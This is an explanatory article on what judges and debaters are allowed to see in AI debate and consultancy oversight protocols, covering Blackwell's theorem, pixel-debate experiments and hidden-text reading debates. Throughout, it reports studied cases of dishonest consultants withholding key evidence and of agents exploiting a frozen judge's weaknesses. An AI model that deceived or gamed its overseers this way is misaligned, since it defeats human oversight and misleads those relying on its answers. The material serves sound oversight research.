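# Restricting what AI models and judges can see in debate and other oversight protocols

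## What is hidden from whom, and why

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker person or model can supervise a stronger AI system. Many proposed methods include an information bottleneck, which is a rule that keeps one participant from seeing part of what another knows or has written.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case, in which two debaters have read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge never sees in full. The judge gets a question with two possible answers, only one of them correct, and each debater argues for a different answer. The debaters may quote short passages, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine. The judge can question both debaters, and when she has heard enough she states how probable she finds each answer.

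The judge here is a person, but a judge can be any person or model that gives the final verdict, and is usually weaker or less informed than the models it judges. The transcript is the record of statements that the judge is allowed to read. Only the debaters have the story, and this gap in access to evidence is called an information asymmetry. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the verdict is correct.

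Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors wrote that experiments would have to show where this holds. In their version, the agents choose what to argue and may agree, but many later experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a falsehood.

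Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, the judge may ask it questions, and no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues had their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which they meant as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward. If the raters cannot tell a true output from a plausible one, the training rewards plausibility. Ordinary chatbot use resembles consultancy more than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of the judge in consultancy.

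### Stand-ins and safeguards

The judge in the story case would do better if she could read the story. The experimenters withhold it because they want to study a supervisor who is less capable than the AI she supervises, and AI systems that could out-think their supervisors were rare in 2018. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the agents information that the judge could not see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". This kind of restriction imitates the ignorance of a future human supervisor.

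Hiding the story from the judge also lets researchers check the verdict, since anyone who has read the story can grade an answer about its plot. They couldn't do this with a question that no human can answer. Researchers call the general approach sandwiching. They let a non-expert use an AI system under some protocol and test whether she reaches an expert's accuracy. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the judge who can't see the story as a common proxy for the non-expert, chosen because repeatable tests of this kind are hard to devise.

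Other restrictions are safeguards, which a designer would keep in real use because they are supposed to make the verdict more reliable or the process less dangerous. Irving and colleagues also describe one of these, for a case where the proposed answer is a hundred-page document that one agent has written so that acting on it, or just reading it, would do harm. If the judge sees only the small parts that the debaters reveal, the other agent can warn her while most of the document stays hidden. They note that this works only if debate itself works. Other safeguards include using a checker that never sees the answer it checks and having an overseer question two copies of a model separately.

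One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the designer would lift the restriction if doing so had no drawbacks. A designer would plainly let the judge read the hidden story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the judge in such experiments as "artificially" limited. They found that every judge model they tried, including the weakest, was most accurate when it simply read the article.

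A good result with a stand-in is therefore weak evidence about safeguards. The hidden-text experiments mostly compare debate with consultancy, and the judge can't see the text in either. If debate wins, that shows an opponent helps such a judge, not that hiding the text does. Kenton and colleagues did test the effect of hiding the text, and judges did worse when they couldn't see it.

Knowing less also differs from reasoning less well. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, concede that their strong and weak participants differ only in access to information. They add that their results depend on verified quotes, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that in earlier work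 debate's lead over consultancy shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. Retrieval wouldn't help a judge who already has a difficult proof in front of her.

Some newer experiments use no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model debate little-known scientific and technological developments before laypeople and weaker models. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the results for model judges were mixed. These results are evidence about a gap in ability, but the evidence is rough because Carro, Mester and colleagues infer the models' abilities from benchmark rankings. The results don't bear on whether to withhold information from a judge.

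### The argument that more information never hurts

Anyone who proposes a safeguard has to account for a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Evidence B is a "garbling" of evidence A if someone holding A could produce B by deleting parts of A or adding noise, without any further knowledge of the truth. Blackwell showed that a decision maker who updates her beliefs correctly and then picks the best action does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision and its stakes. The converse also holds, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. If every such decision maker does at least as well with A as with B in every decision problem, B must be a garbling of A.

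Let V(E) be the payoff someone can expect if she sees evidence E and acts on it as well as possible. If A includes all the evidence in B, someone who has A can always ignore the rest and act on B alone, so V(A) is at least as large as V(B).

In oversight, the theorem implies that hiding information from a judge can improve her verdict only when one of the theorem's assumptions fails. A transcript that contains only verified quotes is a garbling of the full transcript, which also includes the debaters' prose, and a judge who gets the full version can skip the prose. She can still do worse with it for four reasons, all of which occur in practice: she misuses the evidence, the speakers write something different because they know what she will see, her verdict is one of several that someone means to combine, or reading takes time or effort.

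### Where the argument gives way

Evidence can lead a judge to a worse decision if she misinterprets it. A numerical example in Whitmeyer (2023), *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, can be adapted to show this. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Accepting it gains 20 points if it is true and loses 30 if it is false, and rejecting it gains nothing, so she should accept only if the probability that it is true is above 60%. She then sees evidence that either disproves the claim or raises its probability to about 56%. A careful judge rejects the claim in both cases. A judge who overreacts takes the favourable evidence to mean 62.5% and accepts, losing nearly 2 points on average each time she does. Without the evidence, she would have rejected the claim and lost nothing.

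Underreaction is a milder problem. Whitmeyer cites earlier results showing that a judge who moves too little from her starting belief is never worse off with some evidence than with none, though she can do worse with more evidence than with less. He then proves that no rule that systematically distorts the correct belief can guarantee, as Bayes' rule does, that more information never hurts and always helps in some decision.

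Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) make a similar point about collecting evidence in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. They ask what data to gather when someone else will act on it by a fixed rule, such as a trained and frozen prediction model. For rules that depend on the evidence only through the correct posterior belief, they show that more informative data never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief. Concavity means that splitting a vague belief into more definite ones never raises the average loss. The best possible rule always meets this condition, but other rules may not. A language model reading a transcript is not even guaranteed to act only on the correct posterior belief.

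Actual judges show signs of this. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read debates, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2 improved in the same setting. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a debater model and a judge model. In two pairings, the judge checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, and gave verdicts that were no better.

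Blackwell's theorem does not account for speakers, who adapt to what the listener will see. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the standard example from economics. Two firms choose at the same moment how much to produce, and they earn equal profits. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's choice before making its own, the first firm produces more, knowing that its rival will have to cut back. With the simplest demand curve (the price is one minus total output, and production is free), the second firm's profit drops from 1/9 to 1/16, even though it has more information. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) contains similar cases in which a listener who learns something before the conversation ends up strictly worse off.

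The concern for oversight is that a model rewarded for convincing a judge will learn whatever arguments work given what the judge can see. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a lone consultant's arguments were selected more strongly for persuasiveness. Showing the judge only verified quotes reduces the reward for eloquence, but restricting what the judge sees can also help a dishonest consultant, who can leave out a passage that would disprove his case if he knows the judge cannot read the story. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancies to key evidence that a dishonest consultant had kept from them.

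When judges' verdicts will be combined, hiding them from the other judges helps keep their errors independent. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time and err independently produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the panel is right only 70% of the time, though the copiers may feel better informed. Discussion can be more harmful than copying because it can lead judges who were right to change their votes. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, a judge who alone was right switched more often than a judge who alone was wrong, even when the correct judge had been more confident. Diverse panels reversed the pattern, so the danger seems to depend on who sits on the panel as well as on what they see.

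Finally, reading takes time. Irving and colleagues mention questions about a ten-gigapixel image or the whole internet, which no judge could look through. Michael and colleagues penalized long debates. Their judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Another round was therefore worthwhile if she expected it to help as much as raising that probability from 80% to 83%. Without the penalty, the debaters could in principle have continued until they had quoted the entire story. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, leaving only the answer and one independent critique, they saw no measurable change in the judge's performance.

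### A break-even example

Whether restricting what a judge sees improves accuracy depends on how often speakers are deceptive. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a judge who reads full arguments is right 80% of the time when the speaker is honest and 30% of the time when the speaker is deceptive, while a judge who sees only short, verified pieces of evidence is right 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. The restriction lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points with honest speakers, who can explain less, and raises it by 30 points with deceptive speakers, who have less to exploit. In this example, the restriction improves overall accuracy if more than a quarter of speakers are deceptive.

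Let d be the share of deceptive speakers. Judge accuracy is then

- with full arguments: 0.8(1 − d) + 0.3d = 0.8 − 0.5d
- with short evidence: 0.7(1 − d) + 0.6d = 0.7 − 0.1d

The restricted judge is more accurate only when 0.4d exceeds 0.1, meaning that more than a quarter of the speakers are deceptive. At exactly a quarter, both judges are right 67.5% of the time. More generally, if the restriction lowers accuracy by h points against honest speakers and raises it by g points against deceptive ones, the break-even share of deceptive speakers is h / (h + g), here 10 / 40.

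An ideal judge would not face this trade-off. If the full arguments contained the same verified evidence, she could ignore everything else and still get 70% and 60%. The 30% comes from a judge whom prose can mislead.

The share of deceptive speakers also matters when interpreting experiments. Consultancy experiments usually have half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, and at that share short evidence would do better than full arguments, by 65% to 55%. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants arguing for the answer the model preferred, which was right 88% of the time on questions with a source text. The consultants in the other 12% of cases were mistaken rather than deceptive, but if 12% of speakers were deceptive, full arguments would do better, by 74% to about 69%.

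The threshold can also shift if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge endorses a wrong answer in training, the model learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. If a wrong verdict on a deceptive speaker is three times as harmful as one on an honest speaker, the hypothetical restriction becomes worthwhile at 10%.

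### Who sees what

Several designs restrict what the speakers or a checker can see, but not what the judge sees. The last column of the table shows whether each restriction simulates ignorance for an experiment or would serve a purpose in real use.

| Design | Who faces the restriction | What they do not see | What the rule should prevent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel debate (Irving and colleagues) | Judge | An image, apart from four or six pixels | A judge who settles the question without the debaters | Stand-in |
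| Hidden text (Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues) | Judge | A story or article, apart from short quotes | The same | Stand-in |
| Mostly hidden answer (Irving and colleagues) | Judge | Most of a long proposed answer | Harm from a dangerous answer; overload | Safeguard |
| Word limits (Khan and colleagues; Carro and colleagues) | Judge, through the debaters | Anything beyond the limit | Verdicts that favour length; wandering attention | Safeguard |
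| Private thinking (Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues) | Judge | Reasoning that a debater writes before its argument | A judge who reads the plan behind the argument | Safeguard |
| Delayed display (Michael and colleagues) | Judge | Either speech until both are in | Guessing the liar from the time taken | Safeguard |
| Simultaneous turns (Khan and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues) | Each debater | The opponent's speech in the current round | An advantage for whoever speaks second | Safeguard |
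| Independent voting (Carro and colleagues) | Each judge on a panel | The other judges' answers | Judges who follow one another | Safeguard |
| Isolated copies | A second run of a model | Some or all of the earlier exchange | Two copies that keep to one false story | Safeguard |
| Blinded checker | A model that verifies a claim | The answer or reasoning behind the claim | A checker that repeats the error | Safeguard |

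## Showing the judge only a few pieces of evidence

In the simplest kind of information bottleneck, the judge sees a few facts and hears no arguments about them. All the facts are true, so nobody can lie to her outright. But whoever picks the facts wants a particular verdict, so she has to allow for what they may have left out.

### Two facts out of five

Economists studied this problem before anyone proposed debate for AI. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) described a listener who must choose between two options and has time for only two facts. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday naming the better of two television channels, and the listener wants the channel that was better on most days. Two debaters have read all five reports. One always argues for channel A and the other for channel B, regardless of which is better. They can't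 forge a report, and each shows only reports that favour his own side.

If each report is equally likely to favour either channel, there are 32 equally likely combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of them lead the listener to the wrong channel. A listener who hears nothing and guesses is wrong in 16 of the 32.

Suppose only A's debater speaks, and he has to show two reports. If the listener accepts any two, she is wrong in the 10 combinations where A won on exactly two days. She does better if she requires both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. If A won on three or more days, at least two of them fall in the same group, so A's debater always wins when he should. He wins wrongly in only four combinations, and no rule for a single speaker does better.

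Now suppose each debater shows one report. If they speak at the same moment, even the best rule makes five mistakes, which is worse than having one speaker. If A's debater goes first and B's debater replies, the best rule makes three. This is one such rule, with weekdays in place of Glazer and Rubinstein's numbers:

| A's debater shows | B's debater wins only if he shows |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
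| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If A won on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, its debater shows Monday. B's debater could defeat that only with Tuesday's report, which favours A, so A wins the debate, as it should. If A won only on Tuesday and Wednesday, it loses, because B's debater can answer Tuesday with Friday and Wednesday with Thursday. The rule wrongly lets A win the debate when A won only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. It wrongly makes A lose when A won on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

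Taken literally, one report on each side is a tie. The listener breaks it by considering what the second speaker didn't show. If he answers Monday with Wednesday, she can infer that Tuesday also favours A, because otherwise he would have shown it. Thursday and Friday remain unknown, but A has the majority in three of their four possible combinations. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein add that a listener who understands the debaters' strategies would follow the rule even if she were free to depart from it. People seem to make similar inferences. When the two researchers asked 58 students how to answer a report about Tuesday, about 69% preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's, though both reports carry equal weight.

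With the best possible rule, then, adding an opponent reduces the error rate from 12.5% to 9.4%. But few listeners would think of such a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier version of *Debates and Decisions* (2000) includes a case where the facts concern five cities and the listener can distinguish only Far Eastern cities from the rest. A listener limited to such simple rules does better without the opponent, because her best debate rule makes seven mistakes, while an equally simple rule for a single speaker still makes only four.

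The same version describes a procedure that makes no mistakes. A's debater names three days on which he says A won, and B's debater wins if and only if he can show that one of the three went to B. The listener checks at most one report. Here, a claim that the opponent can refute helps the listener more than another piece of evidence would. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate, and its first speaker makes a claim without proving it.

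### The 2018 pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues built a machine version of this situation with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then froze the judge's weights, so it didn't learn from the debates that followed.

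Two agents saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit, and then they took turns choosing one non-black pixel to reveal, up to a total of four or six. They couldn't alter the pixels. The network scored the digits from the revealed pixels alone, and the agent whose digit scored higher won.

The agents were untrained search programs. Before each move, they tested 10,000 continuations of the game on the judge. Irving and colleagues ran the game on every image with each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked.

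In a harder version of the experiment, the liar did not commit to a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest agent wins, no commitment | Honest agent wins, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement depends on the commitment. Debate adds 37 points with four pixels and 29.5 with six when there is a commitment, but only 11.5 and 15 without one. The figures without commitment are the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge picks one digit out of ten in both setups. With commitment, the honest agent plays a separate game against each lie and can choose pixels that refute that particular lie. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a liar claims that a 5 is a 6 and shows pixels along the curve at the bottom. The honest agent responds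 with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

They explain the result by saying that an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. But the rules can prevent an honest agent from using that evidence. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the agents could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest agent could have disproved an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white, but the game didn't allow it.

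Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game with people, in which the debaters could talk freely about a picture of a cat or a dog but could reveal only one pixel each. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she is right. The judge learns from his silence, much as Glazer and Rubinstein's listener learns from the report that the second speaker didn't show. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game but left formal tests for later.

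The pixel experiment was an early demonstration that others built on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* notes that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier. The original experiment compared pixels chosen in debate with random pixels, but it had no consultancy baseline, so it could not show whether one agent choosing all the pixels would have done just as well.

The judge also didn't learn from debates. It had trained on randomly chosen pixels and treated the agents' selections as random too, so it couldn't infer anything from which agent had revealed which pixels. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed on purpose, because training it together with the agents requires knowing the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

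### A rerun with a consultant

In August 2026, a rerun of the experiment added a consultancy baseline and trained judges. The experimenters published it as a forum post, without peer review, along with their code, result files and the trained judges.

The experiments used MNIST and two harder collections, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They also used a "whitened" copy of each collection, which removes the simple statistical differences between classes so that a linear classifier can only guess. Every image had 36 cells, and the judge, again a small neural network, saw four of them, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways.

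The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which cells it was given. With four random cells, it was right about 61% of the time on MNIST and 31% on whitened CIFAR-10. When the experimenters picked the four cells that best supported the answer of a network given the whole image, the judge came within 2.3 points of that network's accuracy on every dataset.

One agent, the proposer, names a class and reveals cells to support it. In consultancy, it picks all four cells. In debate, it picks two and an opponent picks two, either both at once (the two-turn version) or one at a time (the four-turn version). As in 2018, the agents search for good moves rather than learning them.

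Debate experiments usually assign the consultant an answer at random. In this setup, the consultant instead chooses whichever class it can make the judge believe most strongly. The forum essay *Open consultancy* defends letting possibly deceptive AIs choose what to argue for, provided that training makes their answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

Besides judge accuracy, the experimenters measured selection accuracy, the share of images for which the proposer names the correct class. They treat selection accuracy as the main result because in real use people would rely on the proposer's answer rather than on the judge's verdicts during training.

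They also compared three scoring rules for the opponent:

- **Asymmetric.** The opponent names no class and simply tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class. Criticism costs it nothing, which can leave the judge underconfident in correct answers.
- **Symmetric.** The opponent names a class of its own after hearing the proposer's, and each agent wants its class to outscore the other's. The two may name the same class.
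- **Late commitment.** The opponent names its class only after the agents have revealed all four cells.

### Agents that exploit a frozen judge

The experimenters began with a judge trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018. To see what happens as agents get better at persuading the judge, they used quantilizers, agents designed to stop short of choosing the best option.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a goal without limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's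 likelihood in the original distribution.

A quantilizer limits the damage if the goal is flawed. An action with probability p under the trusted behaviour has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour. If q is 0.1, an action that the trusted behaviour produces once in 10,000 tries comes up at most once in 1,000. As q shrinks, the agent approaches a maximiser and the guarantee weakens.

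In the rerun, an agent at zero strength picks cells at random, and an agent at full strength picks the cells that best persuade the judge. A zero-strength proposer names the class to which the judge gives the highest average probability across all 58,905 possible selections, rather than a random class, which would be right only a tenth of the time.

The table compares this average with full-strength consultancy and debate. The debate figures are for the four-turn version under the asymmetric rule. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that sees the whole image, and all the other figures are selection accuracies.

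| Images | Average over random cells | Consultancy | Debate | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 99.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 90.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 97.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 70.88% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 69.62% |

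As the consultant got stronger, it named the right class less often on all six image sets. The drop from zero to full strength ranged from 3.1 points on MNIST to 22.8 on whitened MNIST. A strong consultant can find rare combinations of cells that make the judge confident in a wrong class, and it then names that class. Khan and colleagues saw a similar decline with consultants arguing about a text.

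Debate's selection accuracy stayed roughly flat. At full strength, it ranged from 4 points below to 1.8 points above the average over random cells, and it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than that of full-strength consultancy. When both debaters were equally strong, debate's best result at any strength beat the average by at most 2.87 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

By contrast, the judge's own accuracy rose on five of the six sets as the consultant became better at choosing informative cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. Accuracy peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On plain MNIST, it kept rising.

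At each protocol's best strength, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on four of the six sets. Two of the four cells in a debate come from an agent that is trying to lower the judge's score for the proposed class, which makes the evidence harder to read. When the experimenters strengthened only the opponent, the proposer tended to name the right class slightly more often but the judge did worse, so an opponent can discourage a false claim without making the evidence clearer.

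### Judges that learn from the protocol

A frozen judge makes errors that training could prevent, so the experimenters trained other judges on the selections that each protocol produces. At every step, the agents searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the experimenters then updated the judge towards the true class. A judge trained this way comes closer to Blackwell's ideal decision maker because it learns how much weight to give selected evidence.

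Half of these judges saw only the cells, and half also saw the class the proposer had named, plus the opponent's class if it had named one. The table gives the results for two-turn debates on MNIST.

| Protocol | Claim hidden: proposer right | Claim hidden: judge right | Claim shown: proposer right | Claim shown: judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79% | 95.79% | 94.42% | 94.42% |
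| Debate, asymmetric | 92.60% | 92.30% | 93.37% | 93.34% |
| Debate, symmetric | 93.80% | 58.41% | 94.02% | 94.02% |
| Debate, late commitment | 88.08% | 87.83% | 94.05% | 94.07% |

Consultancy lowered a frozen judge's accuracy, but when the judge was trained, no form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. Debate's largest lead in the main experiments was 0.77 points, on whitened Fashion-MNIST under the symmetric rule. That is little more than one standard error if the test used the usual 10,000 images, before counting any variation between training runs.

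Judges that saw the claim learned to accept it almost every time, which is why the last two columns nearly match. The proposer still has a reason to be right, because the judge doesn't score all claims equally. Training penalizes the judge for accepting a false claim, so it learns to lower its score when the cells show that a claim is false. The proposer then does best by naming a class that the cells can support, which is usually the true one. The judge still accepts some false claims because four cells aren't enough to check everything.

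Hiding the claim hurt the judge's accuracy most under the symmetric rule. When the proposer's class is strong enough to beat any rival, the opponent's best move is to name the same class. Neither agent can then win or lose, so neither has a reason to reveal informative cells. A judge that couldn't see the claim saw what were in effect random cells, and its accuracy fell to 58.4%, below the 60.6% it would get from truly random cells. The proposer was still right 93.8% of the time. The experimenters designed the late-commitment rule to avoid this problem. The opponent must commit to a class of its own, but it can't cancel the contest before the agents have revealed the evidence.

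The effect of hiding the claim is harder to measure under the other rules. Consultancy judges did slightly better without the claim, and debate judges did better with it. But the two groups of judges used different networks, which could explain differences of about a point.

To test whether the judges used the structure of the debate, the experimenters trained comparison judges on the same four cells in shuffled order, so that these judges could not tell which agent had revealed which cell. When the claim was hidden, shuffling lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn asymmetric debates, and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn ones. Some of this drop may be because judges who saw the original order could work out which digit the proposer was defending. When the claim was visible, shuffling made little difference to accuracy.

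The judge's task also affected the results. In a design the experimenters abandoned, the judge learned only to say whether the proposer's claim was correct, without classifying the image. Selection accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of chance, for ten of the thirteen judges, even though their training error kept falling. This can happen when the judge learns to predict, correctly, that nearly every claim is false, which gives the proposer no reason to make true ones.

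### How much the opponent contributes

The experimenters conclude that the opponent helps mainly by stopping the proposer from reaching the unusual combinations of cells that fool a weak judge. They had looked for a stronger effect, because complexity theory suggests that an opponent lets a judge settle questions it could never settle by checking one side's evidence. If debate's advantage came from this, it should persist when the judge is well trained, but in these experiments it disappeared.

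The result with frozen judges supports this interpretation. Debate did about as well as an agent that didn't select evidence, as one would expect if the opponent only cancels the proposer's attempts to exploit the judge. That is still useful. On these figures, anyone who must rely on a judge with fixed weaknesses, whether a frozen model or a person, would prefer debate to a strong consultant.

These results depend heavily on the use of images, however. Random cells from a picture carry a lot of information, and averaging over all of them raises accuracy on MNIST from 60.6% to 93.5%, which leaves debate little room to do better. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would hardly ever answer a question about it. Averaging over random lines might do no better than guessing, so an agent that could find the right line would be far more useful than one that picks cells from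 an image.

The average is also an unrealistic baseline because it requires 58,905 separate looks at different parts of the image, which together cover everything the judge was not supposed to see. A small network can do this, but nobody could ask a person for that many verdicts on one question.

The protocols also used their search budgets differently. With trained judges, each could test 1,296 possible plays per image. The consultant compared 1,296 complete selections, while the proposer in a two-turn debate compared only 36 pairs of cells, testing each against 36 replies. More search helps a consultant that faces a trained judge. In a separate run on whitened Fashion-MNIST, the consultant's accuracy was 76.6% with 1,296 selections and 73.6% with 324.

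With trained judges, four-turn debates did worse than two-turn ones, and the experimenters had no clear explanation. Limited search may also explain this result, since the agents considered only six random cells at each of the four turns. With the frozen judge, where the agents searched exhaustively, two-turn and four-turn debates performed almost identically.

The size of the judges matters as well. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, an opponent helps a listener who uses the best rule, but that rule is complicated, and a listener limited to simple rules does worse with an opponent than without one. The small networks in the rerun may likewise have learned to trust the claim because they could not learn a subtler rule. The experimenters accept that larger judges with more complex images might make better use of the debate. They also note that their training method requires knowing the true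 class of every image, so it shows what a well-trained judge could do but doesn't provide a way to train one for questions that nobody can answer.

No one has independently reviewed the work, so the size of an effect is a rough guide to how far to trust it. Drops of more than 20 points in consultancy on two of the image sets are hard to attribute to chance. Claims that depend on a difference of one or two points, including whether debate is slightly better or worse than a consultant facing a trained judge, are much less secure.

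The judges also received no arguments. As a minimal substitute, the experimenters let the agents attach a one-bit symbol with no preset meaning to each cell. The agents used the symbols mainly to repeat the proposer's claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, judges in two-turn debates were right 45.4% of the time with the symbols and 45.9% without them.

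A judge with unlimited time to think wouldn't need arguments, since it could work out for itself what follows from the evidence. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but can't process all of it. The experimenters therefore suspect that debate helps more when the judge is short of computation than when it is short of evidence, and a test with four cells and no words could not detect that benefit.

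## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the most studied form of debate, the judge is kept from seeing a story of about 5,000 words instead of a picture. The debaters argue about the story in prose, and the judge sees only their arguments and the short, verified quotes they choose.

Much of this work came from New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described the goal of their shared research as finding a way to get reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

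### How a debate runs

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used only its science fiction stories and only its hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. Of the four answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help, and in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%.

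A debate in their version has four steps:

1. Each debater gets one of the two answers at random. The judge reads the question and states how probable she finds each answer.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, of which at most 250 can be quotes.
3. The judge writes up to 750 characters in reply. She can ask questions, request a particular passage or explain how she currently reads the dispute. She also updates her probabilities, which the debaters can see.
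4. She then either ends the debate, which makes those probabilities her verdict, or accepts a small penalty to her score and hears another round.

One round can reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. A consultant gets twice as much space as each debater, 1,500 characters with up to 500 characters of quotes, so a round of consultancy can contain as much text as a round of debate.

A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gives to his answer. If she ends at 80% for one answer, the debater defending it scores −0.32 and his opponent scores −2.32. Only the judge loses points for extra rounds. If the debaters did too, one who expected to lose would have a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

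In the original debate proposal, the judge was supposed to vote against any debater she caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters also misread passages. They instead asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Most judges still turned against a debater after an obvious lie.

### Judges who could skim the story

The first experiments did not hide the story completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for the correct and the incorrect answers. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three passages from the story. The two sides wrote independently.

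The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story for each question. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw passages the writers had selected, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. The table splits their accuracy by who had found the wrong answer tempting when QuALITY's makers tested the questions.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and passages | Story, passages and arguments |
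|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The selected passages raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with the passages alone, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. These 21 were about as accurate as the others.

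The arguments may not have helped because nobody had answered them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring writers to rebut the earlier arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the more accurate half of 32 candidates, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the selected passages, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the rebuttals too.

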